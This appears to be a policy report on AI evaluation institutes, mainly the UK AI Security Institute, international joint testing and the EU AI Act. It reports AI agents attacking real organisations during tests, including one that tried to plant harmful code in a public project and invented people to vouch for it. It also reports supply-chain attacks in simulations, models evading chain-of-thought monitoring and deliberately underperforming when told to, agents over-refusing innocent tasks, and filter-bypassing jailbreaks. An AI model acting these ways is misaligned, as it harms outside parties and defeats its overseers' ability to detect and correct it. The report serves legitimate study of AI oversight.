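Ten attempts are too few to rank models that score about the same. A model that finishes three times in ten could have a true success rate between about 11% and 60%, so the table doesn't show whether the first Mythos Preview checkpoint was better than GPT-5.5. The two were also close on the expert-level tasks in a set of 95 shorter hacking tasks, where GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% and Mythos Preview passed 68.6%. No model had completed an expert-level task before April 2025.

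"The Last Ones" was also an easy target because it had no defenders and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with an American security company, SpecterOps. It deliberately planned no route through the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Staff predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first try. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

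Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a true success rate of at least roughly three-quarters, so this result is much firmer than the earlier ones. But the conditions were unusual, because the testers had turned off the models' safeguards and nobody was watching the network or responding to intruders. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration mistake also let the models start further inside the network than the institute had intended. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If it started with the same advantage, its failure suggests that the newer models really had improved.

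### What agents did without permission

UK AISI made its most alarming finding by accident. In July 2026, it ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. It gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools. In ten of the runs, an agent went beyond the simulated network and acted against real people or organisations, 19 times in all. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 of these actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs, and two to GPT-5.6 Sol, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took no such actions in their combined 44 runs.

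Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, but in the worst case, one tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. The project's human maintainer rejected the code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that several cases had come close to causing it.

The institute's own decisions made this more likely. It had switched off the developers' classifiers, and some of its instructions wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution. The software developer Simon Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet connection and the missing classifiers. OpenAI notes that the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits. But they did not explicitly forbid the agents from using the internet against outsiders. The behaviour began on 25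 July, and the security team did not notice it until 28 July, when general monitoring picked up unusual data transfers.

The accident weakens the case for assuming that a government tester is safe. The institute stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, told the people affected and published what had happened. It now requires staff to justify internet access in its tests, is adding live monitoring, and plans an independent review by METR. It ran the later Zero Energy tests with the internet off.

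The institute also used what it had learned to build a new test. The model gets a difficult hacking exercise in which internet access seems to have been left on by mistake, but other AI models simulate the internet, so no real systems are at risk. The testers count how often the model carries out a supply-chain attack, planting harmful code in software that other people will install. GPT-6 Astra did this in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

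OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, gives a lower figure from the same institute. Astra carried out the unwanted behaviour in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, when the instructions didn't mention the internet. The two figures probably come from different sets of runs or ways of counting, so the comparison between models is more informative than either rate alone. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the behaviour fell to two runs in 500. Clear instructions help a great deal, but at that rate a company could still expect about 40 attacks in 10,000 such tasks.

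Astra may have behaved this way because it suspected that the environment was simulated. Its reasoning often raised this possibility and sometimes identified real mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes the target is fake, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave outside a test. However, UK AISI notes that in earlier incidents, other models wrongly concluded that real systems were simulated and then attacked them.

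### Persuasion trials

UK AISI also studies how models can change people's opinions. In its experiments, published in *Science* in December 2025, almost 77,000 British adults talked to 19 models about political issues. The way developers trained and instructed a model after its initial training affected its persuasiveness more than its size did, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

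*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint from the institute and Oxford (Hackenburg et al.), found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. These trials measured effects on people directly, so the results don't depend on how closely a simulated network resembles a real one. But a developer can't fix persuasiveness like a security flaw, because the same ability makes a model good at teaching or explaining.

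### Who tested GPT-6 Astra, and what OpenAI did about it

Astra offers the best chance to see what a government evaluation adds, because its system card describes the work of several outside testers.

| Subject | Outside testers described in the card |
|---|---|
| Whether the model stays within its instructions | UK AISI, Apollo Research |
| Whether overseers can follow its reasoning | UK AISI |
| Hacking ability | Irregular |
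| Biological knowledge and safeguards | SecureBio |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Four private red-teaming organisations |

The others are private organisations, so the card describes private testing of the capabilities most closely linked to severe misuse, while the British government's testers looked mainly at loss of control. OpenAI also based its decision to rate Astra "Critical" for hacking largely on its own investigation, described in *Path to Astra*. Three months later, UK AISI showed that Astra could take over a well-protected network.

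UK AISI's results conflicted with OpenAI's on whether Astra stays within its instructions. In UK AISI's simulation, Astra carried out supply-chain attacks more than four times as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded from its own tests that Astra was the better aligned of the two. It replayed 54,218 of its internal coding tasks and flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also planted a vulnerable server that the models had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in during 59.6% of the hardest exercises, and Astra never did.

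Both can be right, because a model might have learned to avoid one kind of forbidden target without learning to avoid forbidden targets in general. OpenAI had modelled its planted server on the Hugging Face breach, and its staff concentrated on preventing a repeat. An outside team with a different recent accident in mind looked elsewhere. This is the clearest public example from 2026 of the institute finding something that a developer's own tests had not shown.

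UK AISI's testing doesn't seem to have changed the release. The card OpenAI published at launch included the institute's warning but no equivalent figure for GPT-5.6 Sol in that test. The institute published the comparison on 28 September, 25 days after launch.

UK AISI also warned that Astra might be harder to supervise. Overseers often read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Astra could solve competition maths problems that take people about 31 minutes without writing any reasoning, compared with under four minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. It could also shape its written reasoning as instructed in 93% of tests, up from 48%. In some long hacking tests, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries that OpenAI normally supplies were missing. The institute ran out of time for more realistic tests and drew no conclusion about whether Astra would evade its overseers in practice.

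OpenAI had found the same decline in its own tests but released Astra anyway, because it judged the model more likely than its predecessor to respect restrictions. It added a system that monitors Astra for signs of misbehaviour when customers use it, but attributes that system to its experience of using Astra internally. The card's sections on UK AISI's findings don't mention any change OpenAI made because of them.

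This is the best-documented case of a developer receiving worrying results from the institute and releasing the model without a recorded response. The release may still have been reasonable, because OpenAI reserved the most sensitive hacking abilities for vetted users, and UK AISI noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block the attacks the institute had seen. In late September OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over similar behaviour, but public accounts credit its own researchers.

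### Changes that developers made

The strongest evidence of influence is older and concerns safeguards. In September 2025 UK AISI described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI to improve their models' security, and both companies published their own accounts. Anthropic said that British and American government testers had built a universal jailbreak by disguising harmful exchanges so that its filters missed them. It then redesigned its safeguard system instead of only blocking that method. OpenAI said that UK AISI had tested the protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and that some of the findings led to engineering fixes, changes in enforcement and further classifier training.

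These accounts nearly meet the test for counterfactual influence, since the people who changed the safeguards gave the testers' findings as the reason. But the companies had an interest in flattering two governments that might regulate them, and their own staff might have found the same weaknesses later. Even if they had, fixing a universal jailbreak a few weeks earlier would still be worthwhile.

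The institute's one published measure of the overall trend is how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, which rose from minutes to several hours with a later generation of models. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement. The developers were responsible for most of that improvement, and nobody has estimated how much was due to British testing. Every system the institute tested could still be bypassed somehow.

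The Chinese developer Moonshot may be a third case. It reduced its next model's hacking abilities after UK AISI tested Kimi K3, but a draft Chinese export ban could equally explain the reduction. There is little evidence about Google. By October 2026, UK AISI's blog had announced evaluations of individual models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot, but none devoted to a Google model.

The institute confirmed what Anthropic had claimed about Mythos Preview. Anthropic had decided on its own to limit who could use the model, and people disagreed about whether it was as dangerous as the company said. *That Mythos moment*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, explains that UK AISI was well placed to settle the matter because it had run the same hacking tests since 2023 and could compare Mythos Preview with earlier models. The institute's result gave other governments a reason to take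 the model seriously that didn't depend on Anthropic's word.

### Access by consent

All of this work on unreleased models stops if a developer refuses, and it may also stop if the US government does. In October 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was now testing the latest generation of models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government", according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). That wording suggests that American officials had some say. They very likely did, since the June export order against Anthropic had made no exception for British testers.

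Developers have reasons to keep agreeing to tests. They get free work from specialists, and customers give more weight to a favourable result from a respected institute than to the company's own assurance. A company that refused after its rivals had accepted would also invite questions about what it was hiding. UK AISI can test open-weight models without permission, as it did with China's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, but only after their release, when the developer can no longer withdraw them.

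The institute also has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, because it needs their consent to test their models. The British government is adding to that pressure. techUK's *Budget Bytes* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will supply up to £200 million in credits and access to their models for a new national biosecurity laboratory. There is no sign that this has softened any test, and the Astra result was unflattering. But the institute's judgement would be easier to trust if the government were not accepting such large gifts from the companies the institute examines.

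### Whether others could do the same work

The American institute, CAISI, could in theory make UK AISI redundant, because it is closer to the developers and answers to a government that can restrict their models. But it currently has about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, and the two institutes have often tested models jointly, dividing the work between them. If Congress gave CAISI a budget like UK AISI's, the case for a separate British tester would be weaker.

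Private testers are a more immediate substitute for UK AISI. Irregular found that Astra could solve 86 of the 226 hacking challenges in its hardest suite, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, and OpenAI had that result in time for the launch. OpenAI would have learned that Astra was much better at hacking even without UK AISI.

It might not have learned about the supply-chain attacks, and the public would have been less likely to find out. A government institute doesn't depend on the developer for income and can publish a comparison that embarrasses the developer. It can also draw on knowledge from inside the state, as Britain's did when the NCSC helped with Zero Energy. These advantages matter most for questions that companies have little commercial reason to ask, and much less for hacking ability, where paying customers want answers too.

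### What tests miss

Models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Apollo Research had three days to test Astra, and at the highest reasoning setting the model mentioned being evaluated in about half of its runs. Apollo concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour it saw was not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI also told Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate failures, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Nobody has shown that Astra does this unless told to, but a model that did could look much less dangerous than it was.

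These problems make a model's failures harder to interpret than its successes. If a model takes over a simulated network, it can do so, whatever it believed about the test. A model that fails may lack the ability, may have needed a bigger budget or may have held back. Evaluations are therefore much better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. When UK AISI and others failed to find a universal jailbreak in Anthropic's Fable 5, they showed that finding one was hard, but this did not rule out the weakness that alarmed American officials days after the launch.

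Testers also tend to look for things that have already gone wrong. UK AISI built its supply-chain test after real incidents, and it acknowledges that how to spot failures no earlier model has shown is still an unsolved problem. More staff would help it run more tests, but might not help it work out which new failures to test for.

### What the results did for Britain's defences

Measuring a risk reduces it only if somebody acts on the measurement. With Zero Energy, the government's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, acted at once. It warned that some British companies' networks could now be vulnerable, and told organisations to fix known flaws within hours instead of days, disconnect systems that don't need the internet, and take offline old equipment they can't protect. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the NCSC's Peter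 Haigh as saying that only the urgency of this advice was new.

The government's October budget also included £154 million for cyber defences and £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents act without permission, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. UK AISI's accident in July was one such incident, but so were the breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic, and ministers would probably have acted on those alone.

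Knowing about the threat has not made Britain safe from it. In late November, when Britain had the best-funded testing institute in the world, an AI-assisted attack hit the Department for Work and Pensions. On the fifth day, millions of benefit recipients still couldn't use many of the department's online services. The institute can warn a department how quickly it needs to act, but the department still has to replace its old systems.

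The Zero Energy warning also came late to influence the model itself, because GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for two weeks when UK AISI published it. OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version, and that the public version had stronger safeguards and required extra checks for wider access. If OpenAI saw the results before the launch, they may have influenced those safeguards, but the company has not said so.

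### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. These are people from an independent body who work inside a developer instead of waiting for it to send them a model. He committed Anthropic to accepting them whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. The Mint column argued that Britain had already built what the executives were asking for, and that King Charles, who had just met several of them, should point them to UK AISI.

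Embedded evaluators could fix several weaknesses in the present system. UK AISI had too little time with Astra, and an evaluator already inside OpenAI could have started months earlier. Embedded evaluators could also examine models that never go on sale. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and the Medicare website while the company was using them internally, a stage that a test shortly before release would not have covered. An evaluator who watched training could warn a company before it had spent most of the money and set a launch date, when a delay would be much easier to accept.

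The effect of the pledges depends largely on details they leave open, including whom evaluators can tell about their findings. An evaluator who can report a serious concern to a government, or publish it, could change what the company's management decides, but one who can tell only management adds little to the company's own safety team, even with full access. The company might also choose the evaluators. Private groups such as METR or Apollo would count as third parties, as a government institute would, so companies could keep the pledges in full without giving British officials any access.

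A British evaluator in San Francisco would also be a foreign national under American law. An embedded tester from UK AISI would lose access the same evening under another order like the one Anthropic received in June, even if the company wanted them to stay.

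## Other national institutes, joint tests and shared science

Even UK AISI's access to frontier models is insecure. In September 2026, reports said that OpenAI and Anthropic would not let it test their new models. Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined twice within a month to submit a model. But in October a British minister said the institute was testing the latest generation.

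The American institute is much better placed, because all five major American developers have agreed to give it early access. *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their agreements to fit President Trump's AI plans. If developers can refuse access to the best-funded foreign tester, an institute in Ottawa or Seoul can hardly count on getting it.

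### What Canada's institute does

Canada founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of what UK AISI spends. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025) describes a policy office that sits inside a government department and relies on other bodies for most of its research. The National Research Council had begun 13 projects for it, on subjects such as deepfakes, safe robots and AI agents. CIFAR, a research organisation, funds outside academics on its behalf and awarded C$2.4 million in 2025, according to Krista Davidson's *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (2026). The institute has also signed a memorandum with the Canadian developer Cohere and a C$1 million partnership with UK AISI to fund alignment research.

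Much of this work builds knowledge in Canada rather than testing frontier models. That may change, since the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) announced a strategy in June that would expand the institute's ability to carry out "transparent evaluations of AI models".

Canada did get access to a restricted frontier model in 2026, but by another route. In June its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the government had joined Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work, and could use Claude Mythos through its cyber security centre. Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026) reports that Anthropic was adding 150 organisations in more than 15 countries at the time. Canada could use the model to look for security flaws in its own networks, which is valuable, but it joined only as a user, months after Anthropic had finished the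 model.

The Canadian institute's closest contact with a frontier developer followed a mass shooting. In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT because of worrying conversations but had not told the police, and she had opened a second account. Solomon met the company in March and threatened action. He said afterwards that it had promised a direct contact for the national police, a report on new systems for spotting dangerous users, and ways to direct people in distress to local services. According to CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026), by April the institute had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report on them.

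Canada probably influenced OpenAI here, since the promises followed a minister's threat. But OpenAI made them before the institute had examined anything, so they are better evidence of Canada's political pressure than of the institute's skill at testing. They also concern how the company handles dangerous users, not what its models can do.

### How the institutes came together

Governments announced a network of safety institutes at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, and it first met in San Francisco that November. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US; India is not a member.

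The members differ a good deal. France created its evaluation institute, INESIA, in January 2025. According to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Australia took part for about a year before it had a safety institute, drawing on researchers at Data61, part of its national science agency. The EU AI Office is unusual because it also enforces the AI Act.

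In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government explained in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the new name reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, saw the change as part of a wider pattern, since Britain and the United States had both removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes earlier that year. Politics therefore probably played a part. A name about measurement may also make it easier for an American administration that dislikes foreign regulation to remain a member.

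### One model, three scores

The Network's first joint test showed how easily two competent institutes can get different results from the same model. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B on public benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. They used old, easy benchmarks because the aim was to compare methods.

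On school maths problems, the model first scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in the United States'. The three teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They found that they had set different limits on answer length and used different methods to extract the final number. After corrections, the score in Singapore's test rose to 96.2%.

A reading test produced a larger gap, this time without any team making a mistake. The American team scored the model at 82.7, Singapore at 77.5 and Britain at 73.3. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, explains that the Americans told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining their instructions, while the others used basic ones. The American score was therefore closer to the best the model could do.

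Differences like these would matter a great deal if a law depended on the test results. If a government restricted every model that scored above 80 on some dangerous skill, this model would be restricted under the American method but not the British one. A developer could also choose the institute whose method made its model look safest.

### Safeguards in ten languages

The next exercise, in early 2025, tested whether safeguards hold outside English. Singapore ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The English set had 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. The members produced more than 6,000 new translations, though only part of the set was translated into some languages. Another AI model judged each response,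 then speakers of the language checked it, and the human judgement counted where the two differed.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on average, 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, but does not say which model got which score. The rates for most languages were slightly lower than for English, but within about 10–15% of it. Safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models responded acceptably to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts.

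The models were not always safest in English. On privacy, one scored about 8 percentage points lower in English than in its highest-scoring language, and the other about 14 points lower. A developer that tested only in English could therefore overestimate or underestimate its safeguards.

The AI judge disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of responses in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. Most often, the judge accepted a response because it opened with a warning, even though it then gave harmful information. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named man and asked about testing its DNA. The model explained what the test would need and recommended getting legal advice. The judge passed this response, but the human annotator thought it encouraged the user to go ahead.

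Local knowledge also helped testers find faults in the test. The Canadian team, which checked the Cantonese responses, noticed that one prompt about copying T.S. Eliot's poetry did not test for copyright violation in Canada, where the copyright had already expired. A translator could have translated the prompt into Cantonese perfectly without noticing this problem.

### Agents, fraud and hacking

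In July 2025 the Network published its largest exercise, on AI agents. The United States did not take part. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of private information, which set agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including English. The agents could use simulated tools, such as email or a bank account. In some tasks the user asked for help with a crime. In others the request was innocent, but a file contained a hidden instruction to steal data. Other requests were so vague that an agent might send private details to the wrong person.

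The agents' pass rates were far lower than the chatbots' in the ten-language exercise, though the comparison is rough because the models and tasks differed. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that a large closed model passed 46% of the tasks on average and a smaller open-weight one 23%. A failure doesn't necessarily mean that the agent did something harmful, because it could also fail by refusing an innocent request or, in some tasks, by using a tool incorrectly. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks.

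The Canadian team found an example of this problem in Farsi. The large model passed 57.1% of tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi. With 156 tasks, each figure has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the gap is suggestive but not conclusive. But on leaks of private information, the smaller model did 8 points better in Farsi than in English. The team thinks this was because the model was too poor at Farsi to follow the attacker's hidden instructions. A developer that saw only the score might conclude that the model's Farsi safeguards were working. If the team is right, the model could become less safe in Farsi as its Farsi improves.

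The AI judges were less reliable with agents than they had been with chatbots. The better of the two disagreed with people on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. Disagreements were most common in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges often passed an agent that had started a criminal task and then stopped to ask a question, while people counted starting as a failure. Human annotators also disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent should remove a patient's name before sending data to a doctor.

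UK AISI led a separate set of hacking tests, in which Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open models on 119 exercises with ten attempts at each. They then changed one setting at a time to see what affected the score. Rewording the instructions or removing one software tool made little difference, and doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens added almost no successes. Technical faults mattered more. On the easier set of exercises, 40% of one model's failures and 13% of the other's showed signs of missing files or similar faults.

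Some of these lessons became outdated quickly. Seah and colleagues warned that more capable models might make better use of extra tokens. Less than a year later, UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens. An institute that kept the 2025 limit would have badly underestimated the model. The advice to find the point of diminishing returns before choosing a limit is still sound, but somebody has to find that point again for each generation of models.

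### Who ran the models

Members can play very different roles in a joint test. The table shows what each of the smaller members did in the two 2025 exercises.

| Member | Ten-language test | Agent tests | Where it ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led it and ran all ten languages | Led and ran the fraud and leak tests | Both |
| Australia | Repeated the Mandarin test | Ran hacking tests | Both |
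| Japan | Repeated the Japanese test | Checked Japanese and English results | Ten-language test |
| France | Checked French | Tried another model and another way of judging | Agent tests |
| South Korea | Checked Korean | Compared models of different sizes | Agent tests |
| EU AI Office | Took part | Ran hacking tests | Agent tests |
| Canada | Checked Cantonese and Farsi | Checked Farsi and helped analyse hacking results | None documented |
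| Kenya | Checked Kiswahili | Wrote ten fraud tasks, checked Kiswahili and helped analyse hacking results | None documented |

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish authority over a test's design from control of the computers, data, money and model access the test needs. The institutes that led each exercise had both. Kenya gained some authority over design between the two exercises, because its tasks on phishing and impersonation brought local risks into the agent test. But Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the scoring method.

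Canada was in a similar position despite being a rich country, so national income does not explain the division of labour. This position may not have been a problem for Canada either. Adan and colleagues point out that the records can't show whether an institute was unable to run models or chose to do something else. The distinction matters if the partnership ends, because an institute that has only checked other people's results may struggle to test a model alone.

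Hardware is not always the obstacle. Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African evaluation projects. One of them, a speech recognition study by Sunbird AI in Uganda, needed only about 20 hours of processor time. A hospital-scan study led from Barcelona ran on a single consumer graphics card, but the African hospitals that supplied scans did not design or analyse it. A small institute with the right staff can probably afford to test many open models, but money won't get it access to an unreleased model if the developer refuses.

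### What joint tests add

The strongest case for testing in many languages is that a weakness in one language can affect people everywhere. If a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Kiswahili, an attacker in London can use a translation tool to ask in Kiswahili and read the answer. That answer may be worse than an English one, as the Farsi results suggest, but this protection will fade as models improve. Developers could hire speakers of these languages themselves, but they have less commercial reason to where they have few paying customers.

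Joint testing also reveals errors that a single institute might never notice. Singapore had no obvious reason to doubt its score of 89.9% until two other teams got higher scores. A single large institute that repeated its own test would probably repeat the same mistake.

These benefits have so far had little effect on frontier models. The pilot, the ten-language exercise and the hacking tests all used models that were already public. Because the scores were anonymous, no particular developer had a reason to respond, and Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise after July 2025. Seah and colleagues say that the exercise was meant to improve methods and that the results were secondary. By that standard it did fairly well, since the members found faults in their tests and learned how to fix them. There is much clearer evidence that the institutes have become more competent than that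 frontier models have become safer.

That competence could still reach developers indirectly. In 2026 the Network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance for outside evaluators on how to choose a benchmark, keep results comparable, draw out a model's full ability and record what happened. The guidance could improve pre-release tests if private testers such as Apollo Research or Irregular adopt it. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also includes INESIA's advice that evaluators with little time or money first identify the decision their work will inform and the results that would change it. None of the joint exercises was meant to inform a particular release decision.

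### Shared science

Smaller states have also helped scientists from rival countries agree on what they know. The main example is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit in 2023. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and UK AISI provides the secretariat. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. Around 30 countries, including the United States and China, nominated members of its advisory panel, as did the EU, the UN and the OECD. The report reviews research on what AI can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work. It makes no policy recommendations, which probably made it easier for so many governments to take part.

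The *Singapore Consensus* of May 2025 sets out research priorities for assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and keeping control of systems once they are in use. It came out of a conference in Singapore with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including staff from leading American developers and academics from China. Bengio helped plan the conference with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Lan Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing.

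Singapore is useful here because it can host American and Chinese researchers without either side appearing to concede anything. The *Singapore Consensus* also lists research problems that both sides have reason to solve. For example, a better way to detect when a model is hiding its abilities would help developers in both countries. But the agenda has no budget of its own and no deadlines. A developer's work on one of its priorities is weak evidence of the agenda's influence, because the developer's own researchers may have put the problem on the list.

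The *International AI Safety Report* has clearer uses. The *Singapore Consensus* builds on it, and Adan and colleagues cite it when they argue that governments need independent evaluation. It is probably most valuable to governments with few experts of their own, which can use it to check company lobbyists' claims. That should make their laws and purchasing better informed. Connecting either document to a developer's decision to delay a model or add a safeguard is much harder.

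### Specialising without becoming dependent

An institute with C$10 million a year can't copy UK AISI, which spent five months building a single simulated network. A smaller institute is better off doing something that others can't easily do. Singapore has gone furthest in this direction. Besides leading the Network's language tests, it ran a red-teaming challenge in which people from nine countries looked for cultural bias in ten Asia-Pacific languages (*Global Index on Responsible AI*, 2026). Canada and Australia jointly lead the Network's research on AI-generated content.

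Some duplication is still worthwhile. Two or three institutes should repeat any test that might lead a government to restrict a model, because the pilot showed how far one team's score can be from the others. Each institute should also be able to run an open model on its own. Adan and colleagues want every participant in a joint exercise to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of the work. That would cost more than sending results to Kenya or Canada for checking, but those countries would gain skills they could use without the Network.

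A few specialists can handle hacking tests for everyone, because such tests work much the same way in Tokyo as in London, but a test in Hindi needs people who know India. The Network has no Indian member, so Singapore's institute analysed the Hindi results in the agent exercise. Hindi was one of the languages in which the AI judges did worst. Adding India would probably improve the Network's language work more than adding another European member would.

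Britain has meanwhile been making agreements with individual countries. In October 2026 it renewed its AI security partnership with Canada (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026). On 12 November it signed a statement with Norway, which is not in the Network. Under the statement, the two governments will explore closer work between UK AISI and AI Norway (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The institutes would share good practice in security, testing and evaluation, as well as knowledge about what advanced systems can do. The two countries' cyber security agencies would help with work on hacking.

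This could let Norway learn, at little expense, methods that took Britain years to develop. Norwegian officials could also use early warnings about models' hacking ability to decide how quickly to repair their own systems. But the statement creates no legal obligations, sets aside no money for testing and does not guarantee Norway access to any model. The developer may also limit what UK AISI can tell Norwegian colleagues about a model before its launch.

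## Rules made outside the United States and China

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to demand answers from developers of general-purpose models and punish those that refuse. Testing institutes in other countries can't do this. If the office's rules influence developers, companies should have changed their behavior in ways that neither American law nor their own earlier promises explain.

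### What the AI Act requires

The EU AI Act covers models on the European market, wherever their developers are based. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documents, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. They must also tell companies that build on a model what it can and can't do.

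The Act gives developers extra duties if their model carries "systemic risk", which it presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Schwab and colleagues note that a developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is an exception. Otherwise it must test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the harms that concern the Commission: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from attack. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), publishing a model under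 an open licence does not remove these duties.

The Act leaves much of the detail open. For example, it requires developers to report a serious incident involving such a model "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025, is more specific. Its chapter on safety and security sets staged deadlines for incident reports, describes the systemic risks in detail, and commits developers not to proceed with a model in some cases where they might lose control of it.

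Companies can choose whether to sign the Code. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports where the main developers stood in July 2026:

| Position on the Code | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed all of it | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | X |
| Signed none of it | Meta |

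Meta still has to obey the Act, but the Commission can't hold it to the Code's more detailed promises. For companies that signed, following the Code does not guarantee compliance with the Act. Schwab and colleagues explain that only an official technical standard could create a presumption of compliance, and none exists yet for general-purpose models.

The number of large companies that signed suggests that a voluntary code has more influence when a law backs it. Canada also has a voluntary code, but a Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that it matters little because the major frontier developers have not signed it.

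Sources disagree even about whether the Act requires outside testing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that developers of very capable models must have external experts test them. Schwab and colleagues think the rules do not require a third party. If a developer insisted on doing all its testing itself, a court might have to decide which reading is correct.

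### Powers and penalties

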